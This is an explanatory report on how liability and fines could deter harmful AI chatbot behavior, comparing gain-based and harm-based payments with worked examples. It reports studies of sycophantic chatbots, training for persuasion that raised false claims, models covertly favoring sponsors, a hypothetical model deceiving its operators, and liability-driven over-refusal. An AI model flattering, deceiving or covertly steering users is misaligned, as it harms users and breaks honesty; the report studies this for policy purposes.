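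The bill's findings say that a few "commercially benefiting actors" carry out this dangerous work. That is a reason to make them pay, but a victim would not have to prove it. A developer that gave its model away would be liable too, for five years after the release, if the disaster was reasonably foreseeable. This is nearly the opposite of the EU's approach to free software, and it is easier to defend for disasters because a free model can cause as many deaths as a paid one.

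The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* uses revenue only to help determine which developers a state's law covers. The law would cover developers that earn more than $25 million a year from selling AI to people in the state. It would also apply if the victim lived there or if anyone could use the model there, so the revenue figure would rarely determine whether a developer is covered.

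A different part of that bill could help with measuring revenue. Developers would have to keep logs of their models' behavior and their test results for at least six years, and the logs would show how often a behavior occurred. If a developer failed to produce the records, a court deciding whether the model was defective could assume they would have counted against the developer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) comes closer to regulating specific behaviors. It defines "grooming behavior" by a chatbot as a pattern of interaction and sets out a protocol for users at risk of suicide. Any formula based on attributable revenue would need definitions like these, so that a court knows what to look for in the logs.

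### Three formulas for the same behavior

The developer in the earlier retention example has $1.89 billion in annual turnover from one chatbot subscription, $48 million of it due to a single behavior. To keep the comparison simple, we assume that the behavior was unlawful and lasted one year, and that every customer lives where the rule applies.

| Formula | Figure it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
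| AI Act ceiling: 3% of turnover | $1.89 billion | $57 million |
| Australian ceiling: three times the benefit | $48 million | $144 million |
| EU competition formula, counting only revenue from the behavior | $48 million | $19 million |
| EU competition formula, counting the whole product | $1.89 billion | $189 million |

The AI Act ceiling would still be $57 million whether the behavior had earned $1 million or $500 million. The Australian ceiling depends directly on what the behavior earned, but also on what "benefit" means. If a court subtracted the $19 million it cost to serve the extra customers, the benefit would be $29 million and the ceiling about $87 million, or A$100 million if that were higher. If the court couldn't determine the benefit, the ceiling would rise to 30% of turnover, or $567 million, which would give this developer a strong reason to help the court establish the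 $48 million figure.

Under the EU competition formula, the fine depends on which sales count as related. With 20% for the year and a 20% entry fee, it is 40% of those sales. That comes to $19.2 million if only the $48 million counts, or $756 million if all the subscription revenue counts. The 10% cap reduces the larger fine to $189 million.

Neither fine is well matched to the developer's gain, which was $29 million after costs. A $19 million fine would leave the developer about $10 million better off for having broken the law, while the larger fine is more than six times the gain.

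This is because the Commission designed its percentages for cartels. It cites OECD research that found cartels typically raised prices by 15 to 20%. A cartel would have earned most of its sales revenue anyway, so 15 to 20% of one year's sales roughly estimates that year's illegal gain. The $48 million is already just the extra revenue, so taking 20% of it discounts it twice.

Basing the fine on all subscription revenue avoids this mistake, but a percentage that suits price-fixing is then much too high for a behavior that adds little to a large product's revenue. The behavior here added about 2.6% to the developer's revenue, far less than a typical cartel adds to its prices.

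The EU courts' approach would probably favor the broader definition. Under *Team Relocations*, the relevant sales are those within the scope of the violation, even if no one can prove that the violation changed them. If the model flattered everyone, a regulator could reasonably say that the violation related to every subscription. If the behavior appeared only in a separately priced companion mode with $200 million in sales, the regulator would naturally use those sales, and the fine would be $80 million.

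At these percentages, the fine is 40% of related sales, so it reaches the cap of 10% of turnover once those sales make up a quarter of turnover. If the violation lasts two years, the fine is 60% of related sales and reaches the cap when they make up a sixth of turnover. A company with many products may stay below these thresholds. A developer that sells one general-purpose assistant at one price almost certainly won't, so its fine would be the same for nearly any unlawful behavior that affected the whole product.

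The FCA's method has the same problem, since it uses revenue from the "products or business areas" involved. For the most serious breaches, the FCA would take the $29 million gain and add 20% of $1.89 billion, for a total of about $407 million before adjustments. Taking the gain fixes one fault of the EU formula, because the developer would always lose what it had gained. But someone would have to measure that gain, which using a percentage of sales was supposed to avoid.

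## Whether payments should follow the gain or the harm

Disgorgement and fines based on a multiple of the gain both assume that payments should follow the gain. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) argue in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* that payments should usually follow the harm instead. They accept that if courts measured everything perfectly, losing its gain would deter a negligent firm as well as paying for the harm would. But they object that courts make mistakes, and that even a small mistake about the gain can remove the deterrent completely.

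Suppose a chatbot behavior earns a developer $48 million at no added cost, so all of it is gain, and causes $400 million of harm. If a court orders the developer to pay back the gain but underestimates it by 10%, the developer pays $43.2 million, keeps $4.8 million, and has a reason to continue. If the court instead orders it to pay for the harm and underestimates that by 10%, the developer owes $360 million, more than seven times what it earned, so it stops. Even if the court missed 85% of the harm, the developer would owe $60 million, which is still more than it earned.

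### The model behind the argument

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, each person decides whether to commit an act that brings a gain *g* and causes a harm *h*. The court sees the gain as *g* + *γ* and the harm as *h* + *η*, where *γ* and *η* are errors that average zero. People commit the act only if their gain exceeds what they expect to pay.

Suppose people can predict the court's errors. Under gain-based liability, a person pays the gain *g* plus the court's error *γ*. If the court underestimates the gain, the payment is less than *g*, so the person will go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Under harm-based liability, the person pays the harm *h* plus the court's error *η*, and goes ahead only if that total is less than *g*. When the harm is much larger than the gain, the court would have to underestimate the harm by a large amount for that to happen.

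Polinsky and Shavell compare gain-based and harm-based liability using an example of a million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. If only those whose gain exceeds the harm they cause act, the total benefit to society (gains minus harms) is $16.665 million. If the court can misjudge both the gain and the harm by up to $1, the benefit falls by 32% under gain-based liability but by less than 1% under harm-based liability. Even when the court can be wrong by up to $25 about the harm and only $1 about the gain, the benefit falls by 35% under the gain-based rule and 4% under the harm-based one.

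A $1 error does this much damage because the court underestimates about a third of the gains, and everyone in that third goes ahead with the act, including people who gain $2 by doing $100 of harm.

The case for harm-based liability is even clearer if nobody can predict the errors. People then expect to pay less under the gain-based rule than under the harm-based one, and this leads only those whose gain is smaller than the harm to go ahead. But AI developers can probably predict some of the errors. A developer that has tested a behavior on millions of subscribers knows roughly how much the behavior earns, and can often guess that a court relying on conversation logs will arrive at a lower figure.

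Polinsky and Shavell themselves suggest a fairly easy fix, which is for a court to add a margin to its estimate of the gain. In the example, adding 25% to the mistaken estimate of $43.2 million gives $54 million, so the developer loses $6 million by misbehaving. They think this might even be better than harm-based liability for negligent conduct, because lower payments are cheaper to administer. They cite research finding that, car accident cases aside, US injury lawsuits cost nearly a dollar in legal fees and related expenses for every dollar of liability.

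So their case is strong against taking exactly the gain, and much weaker against taking somewhat more.

### When the behavior does more good than harm

A margin makes things worse if the behavior is worth having. Suppose the $48 million comes from a chatbot's encouraging tone. Most people enjoy the tone and find it useful, but it does $5 million of harm to a small group of users. A developer that has to pay for the harm keeps $43 million and continues. If it has to hand over the whole gain, it has no reason to offer the encouraging version.

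This problem arises mainly under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the court in Polinsky and Shavell's model would not hold this developer liable, because the gain exceeds the harm. They are not surprised that strict liability doesn't seem to come with gain-based payments. Copyright is an exception, since even an innocent infringer can owe its profits.

The model counts the wrongdoer's gain as a benefit to society. That makes sense for the encouraging chatbot, because people pay for something they value, but less sense if the developer tricks them into paying. If subscribers pay $48 million for a feature that doesn't exist, the developer's gain is their loss, and society loses nothing if the deception stops. Taking the whole gain is therefore much safer for deception than for a product with side effects.

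The developer's gain can also be much smaller than the benefit to its customers. Someone who pays $20 a month may get advice worth hundreds of dollars. A behavior may therefore be worth keeping even if it causes more harm than the developer earns from it, but neither measure includes the customers' benefit.

### When the company might not get caught

Let *G* be the developer's gain from a wrong and *p* the probability that someone discovers the wrong, sues and wins. If the developer only has to hand over its gain, it expects to pay *pG*, which is less than *G* unless *p* is 1.

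If *p*, the chance of being caught, is 25%, a developer that gains $48 million and must pay back that amount if caught expects to pay $12 million and keep $36 million. To remove the expected profit, a court would have to multiply the payment by at least 1/*p*, which is four. With a multiplier of four, the developer would pay $192 million if caught and nothing otherwise, or $48 million on average.

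This multiplier is difficult to apply because the court has to estimate how often similar wrongs go undetected. If it thinks half of them are detected, it will only double the payment. The developer will then expect to pay $24 million, which is less than its gain. Doubling the gain, as US criminal law allows, is enough only if *p* is at least 50%, and Australia's maximum of three times the benefit is enough only if *p* is at least a third. An ordinary disgorgement order has no multiplier because it can't exceed the gain.

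Harm-based liability also leaves more room for error. With $400 million of harm and a 25% chance of being caught, the developer expects to pay $100 million even without a multiplier. The behavior becomes profitable only if that chance falls below 12%.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that uncertain harm has the same effect. In their example, an act earns the wrongdoer $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If the wrongdoer pays only when harm occurs, it expects to pay $50 under a gain-based rule and $250 under a harm-based one. Only the harm-based rule deters the act, because $250 exceeds the $100 gain and $50 does not.

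Courts can avoid part of this problem by looking at the whole practice. If one in a hundred manipulated subscribers sues, and each recovers only what the developer earned from her, the developer keeps 99% of its gain. But if one attorney general sues over all of them, the developer could lose everything it earned from the practice, including from people who never complained. The developer's expected loss then depends on the chance that the attorney general finds out and wins.

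### Breaking even is not a deterrent

If a court is certain to catch the developer and measures the gain perfectly, disgorgement leaves the developer no worse off for having broken the law. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, points out that disgorgement only makes the wrongdoer break even, though people often describe it as a tough remedy. If it deters anyone, it does so through other losses, such as legal fees and a damaged reputation.

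Huang sees a use for this. Since disgorgement leaves a firm indifferent, a court can sometimes use it in place of another remedy without changing what the firm decides to do. Let *r* be the harm-based payment and *q* the chance that the court orders it, with disgorgement in all other cases. The firm's expected profit is

*q*(*G* − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × 0

This is positive when *G* is greater than *r* and negative when *G* is smaller, so the firm makes the same choice as it would if it always had to pay for the harm.

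Suppose *q* is 20%. A developer that gains $48 million by causing $400 million of harm expects to lose about $70 million, so it stops. A developer that gains $48 million from the encouraging tone and causes $5 million of harm expects to make $8.6 million, so it continues. If the payment always equaled the gain, neither developer would profit from its behavior.

Huang suggests basing payments on the gain when harm is difficult to measure. Courts often refuse to award damages for losses they consider speculative, so those who cause harm pay too little. If a court could take the gain in those cases and charge for the harm in the rest, it would avoid awarding victims an amount it knows is too low.

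But this works only if the developer doesn't know in advance which remedy it will face. The harm from a copied song may be easy to measure, but the harm from flattery almost never is, so a developer could expect disgorgement every time for flattery, and *q* would be zero for that behavior.

The mix is also sensitive to errors when *q* is very small. If the developer has a 1% chance of paying the $400 million, and the court underestimates the gain by 10% the rest of the time, the developer comes out about $1 million ahead on average.

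### Harm that no one can prove

Harm-based liability is a poor deterrent if most of the harm is never proven in court. If the $400 million is spread over ten million users, it comes to $40 each. Few people would sue over $40, and many wouldn't know that the chatbot had harmed them. Even in a class action, the plaintiffs would have to show that the chatbot, rather than a divorce or a bad job, had made them lonelier.

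Suppose the users prove only 10% of the harm. The developer pays $40 million, keeps $8 million and continues the behavior. Polinsky and Shavell do not rule this out. When the wrongdoer can predict the court's errors, their result in favor of harm-based liability holds only if errors about the harm stay below a certain size. They acknowledge that gains may be easier to calculate than harms, but think an approximate figure for the harm is often good enough. That is reasonable for pollution that makes people physically ill, but much less convincing for flattery, where a court might put the harm at almost nothing.

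The best reason for gain-based liability is that harm can be hard to measure. If a court can establish that a practice was unlawful and roughly how much it earned, the court doesn't have to put a price on each person's loneliness, or on the damage that false political videos do to an election. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan rely on this argument for social media. Huang likewise thinks his approach may suit public enforcement, where the harm to society may be hard to prove and compensating individuals may matter less.

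Someone still has to decide that the practice is harmful enough to be unlawful, which requires some evidence of harm, but less than a damages award does. A legislature could reasonably ban chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed therapists without knowing whether the claims cause $50 million or $500 million in harm.

### Taking what a careless firm saved

In *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, Cooter and Porat (2015) propose a gain-based rule for carelessness. The injurer would pay what it saved by skipping a precaution, divided by the probability of being held liable. They describe this as the smallest payment that gives injurers the right incentive to take care.

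Sher recounts an example of a doctor who skips a $20 precaution, which leads to $1,000 of harm. The doctor has a 10% chance of being held liable and owes $200 if found liable. Skipping the precaution therefore costs the doctor $20 on average, the same amount it saves. Ordinary damages would be the full $1,000.

For an AI developer, the precaution might be a $2 million test of how a companion app responds to suicidal users. If a developer that skips the test has a 5% chance of being held liable, it would owe $40 million when it is held liable ($2 million divided by 5%). The court must estimate that 5% chance, though it doesn't need to value a death. If the true chance is 2%, the developer expects to pay only $800,000, which is less than the $2 million it saves by skipping the test.

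Cooter and Porat note that lower payments typically lead injurers to do more of an activity and victims to do less of it. This is an advantage if full compensation would discourage useful activities, or if victims can easily protect themselves. A business that expects only partial compensation for an AI agent's mistakes has more reason to check the agent's work, but a rule about damages probably won't make a lonely teenager more careful.

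The drawback is that a developer may offer too much of a risky product. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that under negligence rules, an injurer who takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and so does too much of the activity.

Suppose each user of a companion app costs the developer $2 in safeguards and still suffers an average of $5 of harm. Under a negligence rule, the developer will want every user who brings in more than $2 after other expenses, although each one costs society $7. Strict liability for the harm would make it consider the full $7. Cooter and Porat's payment encourages the developer to provide the safeguards but doesn't make it pay for the remaining harm.

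Sher objects that a wrongdoer usually gains more than the money it saves by skipping a precaution. Cooter and Porat's payment, like the EPA's calculation, leaves out any revenue the wrongdoer earns because it skipped the precaution. When payments are based on gain, underestimating that gain is the error that matters most.

### Paying for what users do

Full harm-based liability can also be too strong, particularly when a company pays for its users' wrongs. In *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, Hamdani (2002) studied internet companies that had to decide what to block. He argues that a company will block too much if it pays for all the harm its users do but receives only a small part of the benefit.

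In his example, a website owner posts photographs worth 200 each. One in ten infringes someone's copyright, and each infringing photograph does 1,000 of harm. Two screening tools each cost 20 per photograph. Tool A catches half of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. Tool B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the legal ones.

| | Value per photograph to an owner who pays for the harm | Cost per photograph to a hosting company that pays for the harm |
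|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 100 |
| Tool A | 120 | 70 |
| Tool B | 110 | 60 |

The owner chooses tool A, which is also best for society. A company that hosts the website for a flat fee chooses tool B, because it then pays less for infringement and loses nothing when the tool removes a legal photograph.

A chatbot developer can be in the same position. A question about drug doses might come from a nurse or a poisoner, and a good answer may be worth far more to the nurse than the fraction of a cent the developer earns from it. If the developer has to pay for every poisoning, it may refuse to answer either of them.

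The comparison with the hosting company Hamdani describes isn't exact. He says the problem is worse when customers don't know what a company has removed or can't easily leave. People notice a chatbot's refusals immediately, and many can switch to a competitor, so AI developers have more reason than the hosting company to avoid mistaken refusals. His argument is also mainly about wrongs committed by users. If an app's own model manipulates people, the developer can usually change the model without refusing anyone.

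Hamdani shows that a smaller penalty doesn't fully solve the problem when the host charges a flat fee. The host loses nothing by deleting a photograph as long as the customer stays, so it will delete anything suspicious to avoid even a tiny penalty.

He thinks a smaller penalty can work if the host receives a share of the revenue. He calculates that with a 10% share, a penalty of no more than 200 would lead the host to choose tool A. That is correct if the host must use one of the two tools. But with a penalty of 200, the host would lose 11 per photograph with either tool, because it would pay the full cost of screening and receive only a tenth of the revenue. It would break even without screening, so it wouldn't screen. If the owner also paid 90% of the screening cost, a penalty of 100 would make tool A the best choice.

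Limiting liability to the gain leads to the opposite mistake. The flat-fee host earns nothing extra from an infringing photograph, so it would owe nothing and have no reason to look for one. The host with a 10% share earns 20 from each photograph, so it would owe at most 20 for an infringing one. Since only one in ten infringes, its expected payment without screening is at most 2 per photograph, and it wouldn't spend 20 on a tool to reduce that. A chatbot developer with the same limit would let its chatbot answer the nurse but would have little reason to identify the poisoner.

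Capping payments at a multiple of the gain has its own problems. The law professor John Coffee proposed that accounting firms pay for their clients' fraud up to a multiple of the revenue they earn from the client, such as ten times. Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, objects that a firm would owe the same whether the fraud did $100 or $100 million of harm, so it would take too much care over small frauds and too little over large ones. The two sides would also argue over what counts as revenue, such as whether it includes consulting fees as well as audit fees.

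Another of Partnoy's objections applies well to AI. Under Coffee's proposal, an accounting firm that charged a risky client more would also raise its own maximum liability. Similarly, a developer that charged a biology company extra to cover closer monitoring would owe more if something went wrong. Partnoy would instead make the accounting firm pay a percentage of the client's liability, so that its payment rises with the harm.

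Hamdani also proposes having courts or regulators decide how much screening is enough. A company that meets the standard owes nothing, so it gains nothing by blocking more. This fits general-purpose chatbots better than full liability or a limit based on revenue, if someone can set a sensible standard. He warns against making companies liable only for what they know, because they would then have a reason not to look.

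### Disasters larger than the company

The harm from an AI disaster could be much larger than both the developer's gain and the value of everything the developer owns. Economists call a company that can't pay what it owes "judgment-proof." For scale, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

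Suppose a new ability earns a developer $48 million and creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the developer shouldn't release it. But if the developer has only $20 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is then $20 million, so the release still looks profitable.

Taking the developer's $48 million gain only after a disaster would be almost useless, because with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, the developer would expect to pay $48,000. Multiplying the payment by 1,000 to account for those odds would bring it to $48 billion, which the company doesn't have.

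### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of a disaster before it happens. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have been much worse. The damages would be based on the larger risk.

Suppose the risky release above also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same weakness. To make the developer pay for the $1 billion expected harm, the court would add $10 billion after such an accident, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion. The developer could pay that, and its expected payment would far exceed the $48 million. Even if it expected the court to underestimate the risk by 95%, it would expect to pay $50 million and wouldn't release the ability.

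Weil would also consider whether preventing the smaller accident would have reduced the chance of the disaster. If a model deceives its operators while managing a warehouse, better methods for detecting deception might prevent both the accident and the disaster. If a delivery robot breaks someone's foot because its brakes are worn, new brakes would not reduce the risk of a rogue AI, so there should be little or no extra payment.

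The proposal depends on smaller accidents happening first. If the release has only a 1% chance of causing such an accident, the court would have to add $100 billion, which a developer with $20 billion couldn't pay. A 1% chance of losing the entire $20 billion would still outweigh a gain of $48 million, but not a gain of $500 million.

Estimating the probabilities is another difficulty. Weil imagines a system that has one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people, and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. At $10 million per life, roughly the value US regulators use, the expected harm from the first risk is $1 billion, and from the second about $80 billion, counting only people alive today. Nearly all of the payment depends on a probability that no one can check. If the chance of extinction is instead one in 100 million, the second figure falls to $800 million.

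Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that their errors don't matter much as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. In his view, the jury would decide what the developer should have thought about this particular system, which is a narrower question than how likely AI is to destroy the world. But the estimates of each side's experts could still differ by a factor of a hundred, and jurors' errors might not average out.

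Current US law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. Sher cites a Supreme Court decision that limits them to the amount of ordinary damages in some circumstances. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's $10 billion would be 200 times that.

Weil also says, in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024), that developers of systems with dangerous capabilities should have to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Victims could then collect more than the developer owns, and a reckless developer would have to convince an insurer to cover it. But he says in the interview that policies currently tend to stop at about $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths.

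He criticized the California bill, which the governor later vetoed, for tying its civil penalties to the cost of training a model. That cost is easy to calculate but may have little to do with the danger, and the same is true of revenue.

Weil answers the objection that strict liability would discourage innovation by arguing that an AI system worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable to build. Hamdani's argument suggests that this overlooks benefits the developer doesn't capture. If a model helps researchers develop a vaccine, most of the benefit goes to patients, while the developer may earn a few thousand dollars in usage fees. Making the developer pay for all the harm could discourage a project whose total benefits exceed that harm. This matters less for a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster than for ordinary mistakes, because few single projects bring benefits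 on that scale.

### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a leading AI developer causes a disaster it can't pay for, the other leading developers should pay the rest. US states have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, its competitors help pay its policyholders.

Each developer's share would depend on how much risk it poses. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from factors such as the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI products. The total payment would depend on the harm, and revenue would help determine each developer's share.

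Revenue is a questionable measure of risk. Suppose a disaster costs $60 billion more than the responsible developer can pay, and two other developers must cover the shortfall. One earns $50 billion a year from a well-tested chatbot, and the other earns $10 billion a year from a poorly secured model. If revenue alone decided their shares, the developer of the well-tested chatbot would pay $50 billion. A better formula would use test results and security audits, but those are harder to compare than revenue.

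Friedman hopes that developers would watch one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling their models, since each would pay for the others' failures. He suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to make clear that competitors may make such agreements. Developers would also need to see inside one another's companies, since they can't do much about a competitor's secret training run, and getting that access may be the hardest part.

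One objection is that a company may take more risks if others will pay for the resulting harm. Friedman's main answer is to make the company spend everything it has first. But he worries that this could destroy a company that is about to make an important safety discovery, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. The other developers could instead lend the company the money and have it repay them over time.

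The proposal increases the amount available to victims, but a $16 trillion disaster would probably cost more than the whole industry could pay. The proposal also has no effect unless a court finds a developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely do so, competitors will have little reason to worry.

### Choosing between the gain, the harm and the larger of the two

Three variations on the $48 million behavior show when each measure works. The first two each do $400 million of harm, but a court can prove all of it in the first and only $40 million in the second. The third is the encouraging tone, which does $5 million of harm and is worth keeping. The table assumes that the developer is certain to be caught and that the court measures the gain correctly and adds 25% to it.

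| | Pays the provable harm | Pays the gain plus 25% | Pays whichever is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of $400 million, all provable | $400 million: stops | $60 million: stops | $400 million: stops |
| Harm of $400 million, 10% provable | $40 million: continues | $60 million: stops | $60 million: stops |
| Useful behavior, harm of $5 million | $5 million: continues | $60 million: stops | $60 million: stops |

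Harm-based liability is the best choice when courts can measure most of the harm and the company can pay. It is the only one of the three that lets the useful behavior continue. Physical injuries, stolen money and damaged property mostly meet these conditions, as long as enough victims find out and sue.

A payment based on the gain works better than one based on the harm when the law already bans the behavior, the harm is hard to prove and the revenue is easy to separate. An app sold only for making sexual images of real people meets all three conditions. In such a case, the court should take more than the gain, and much more if most such apps escape punishment. Flattery by a general-purpose chatbot meets only one of the conditions. Its harm is hard to prove, but it usually isn't illegal and its revenue is hard to separate.

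Charging the larger of the gain and the harm protects against a serious underestimate of either one. If a court can see only a tenth of the harm, the gain still sets a minimum payment. If the company has hidden most of its revenue, a payment based on the harm may still be large enough to deter it. But both amounts can be too low at once, particularly for a wrong that is rarely detected, so this approach also needs a margin and a multiplier. It also stops the useful behavior, so it suits only conduct that the law wants to eliminate. It therefore fits a knowing violation of a specific ban much better than strict liability for anything a chatbot does.

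Sher's rule of harm plus half the extra profit is a compromise. The developer of the encouraging chatbot would pay $26.5 million and keep $21.5 million, so it would continue. But the developer that causes $400 million of mostly unprovable harm would pay $44 million and keep $4 million, so it would also continue.

None of these payments is enough for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Weil's punitive damages are the most promising of the liability proposals for that case, because a court could impose them after a smaller accident, while the company still has money. If no smaller accident comes first, the only protection is a rule that applies before release, such as mandatory insurance or a required safety test.

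## How developers would change training, pricing and release

Taking away the gain from a harmful behavior changes a developer's decisions only if the behavior makes money. Several experiments suggest that flattery does, but nearly all of them measure what people prefer or intend to do, because developers rarely publish data on what their customers do.

### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

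Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got a sycophantic version rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than those who got a non-sycophantic one. They were also 25% more convinced they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends.

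The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that they told the other version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Some of the 13% may therefore reflect only a dislike of being scolded by a chatbot. The figure is also based on what people said they would do, and nobody checked whether they came back.

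In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option. They had 500 people chat briefly with three unlabeled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the agreeable chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

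The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom talked to an assigned chatbot every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it than people with the neutral one did, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The trial can't show whether flattery keeps customers, because participants were recruited to follow a schedule and had no subscription to renew.

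People's preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), users compared two kinds of answers to personal questions, ordinary ones and ones from retrained models. They favored the ordinary answers when asked for an immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery, more of them chose the retrained models' answers, though not significantly more than half. A developer that trains on quick ratings could therefore end up with a different model from one that trains on considered judgments.

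The evidence that user dependence raises revenue is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a survey of chatbot users, 439 of whom completed the follow-up. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start had higher odds of still using it later, but neither using it for companionship nor confiding in it significantly predicted continued use. People who like a product tend to use it more and keep it longer, so the link between early and later use doesn't show that making users dependent would raise revenue.

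### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The most useful evidence from real customers concerns OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. To train such an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that this update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

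OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing them with everyone else. Four employees said that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the new version was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users in the test had liked it.

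OpenAI finished rolling out a more flattering version of its model on a Friday. The company's most vocal users hated it, and by Monday OpenAI had started restoring an earlier version. This is the best evidence against the premise that flattery increases revenue, since a behavior that looked good in the A/B test embarrassed the company within days. It isn't conclusive, because the people who complain online may differ from the hundreds of millions who don't, and OpenAI hasn't published how the update affected subscriptions.

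Later events support the premise. OpenAI's chief executive said the version it restored was also too sycophantic, yet it remained the default. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and handled mental health crises better, but some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange," telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

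Mild flattery may keep customers better than blatant flattery, which may drive them away. Similarly, in the companion-app experiments, the farewell that kept people longest was also one of the least annoying.

### Training models to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win customers also makes it dishonest. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between pairs of messages. The researchers trained each model on the messages most of the audience preferred, and in one version also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

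The table shows the results for that version of the training. The win rate is the percentage of contests the trained model won against the same model without that training, so 50% would be a tie.

| Model and task | Win rate after training | Misleading or false messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
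| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

Training made the messages more successful in all six rows and less honest in five. The sales gain also appeared in tests with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

But these results don't show that the false claims produced the sales. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose by 0.32 percentage points, while its win rate rose by 5.9 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the improvement. For Qwen's social media posts, the additional disinformation could explain at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

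A developer could therefore filter out the false claims and probably keep most of the extra sales. But a purely gain-based rule would give it little reason to do so, because if false claims earn almost nothing, a court would take almost nothing. Qwen's sales pitches are the clearest example, since they became more misleading but sold hardly any better. A payment based on buyers' losses, or a fixed fine for each false claim, would work better for that kind of dishonesty.

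### Chatbots that carry advertising

OpenAI shows ads on its Free and Go plans but not on its other paid plans, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). By May 2026, companies with documented ads in their assistants mostly placed them in clearly labeled units. Researchers have tested a more troubling arrangement, in which the operator secretly tells the model to favor a sponsor.

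*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models by Wu and colleagues. After a gentle instruction from the operator, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, who chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared in ordinary search results. But when the researchers offered a choice between keeping the book and taking $1, they found no significant drop in how much people valued the books.

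If that finding holds for bigger purchases, hidden sponsorship could be profitable even when victims can't prove much loss. Gain-based liability would suit these cases well because the sponsor's payments are on record and US law already prohibits many deceptive ads.

Users can also defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tests prompts that they could add to a request. The best one, about 30 tokens long, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect the advice before they think of adding the prompt.

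Outsiders would have some trouble detecting hidden sponsorship. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 chatbot answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. The audit didn't test whether anyone had paid for those preferences. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so an investigator would need to repeat each question many times to distinguish a paid preference from chance.

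### What losing the gain would change

Nobody seems to have measured how an AI developer responds when it has to give up the revenue a model behavior earned, so predictions have to rely on economic theory, other industries and evidence on how developers choose their models.

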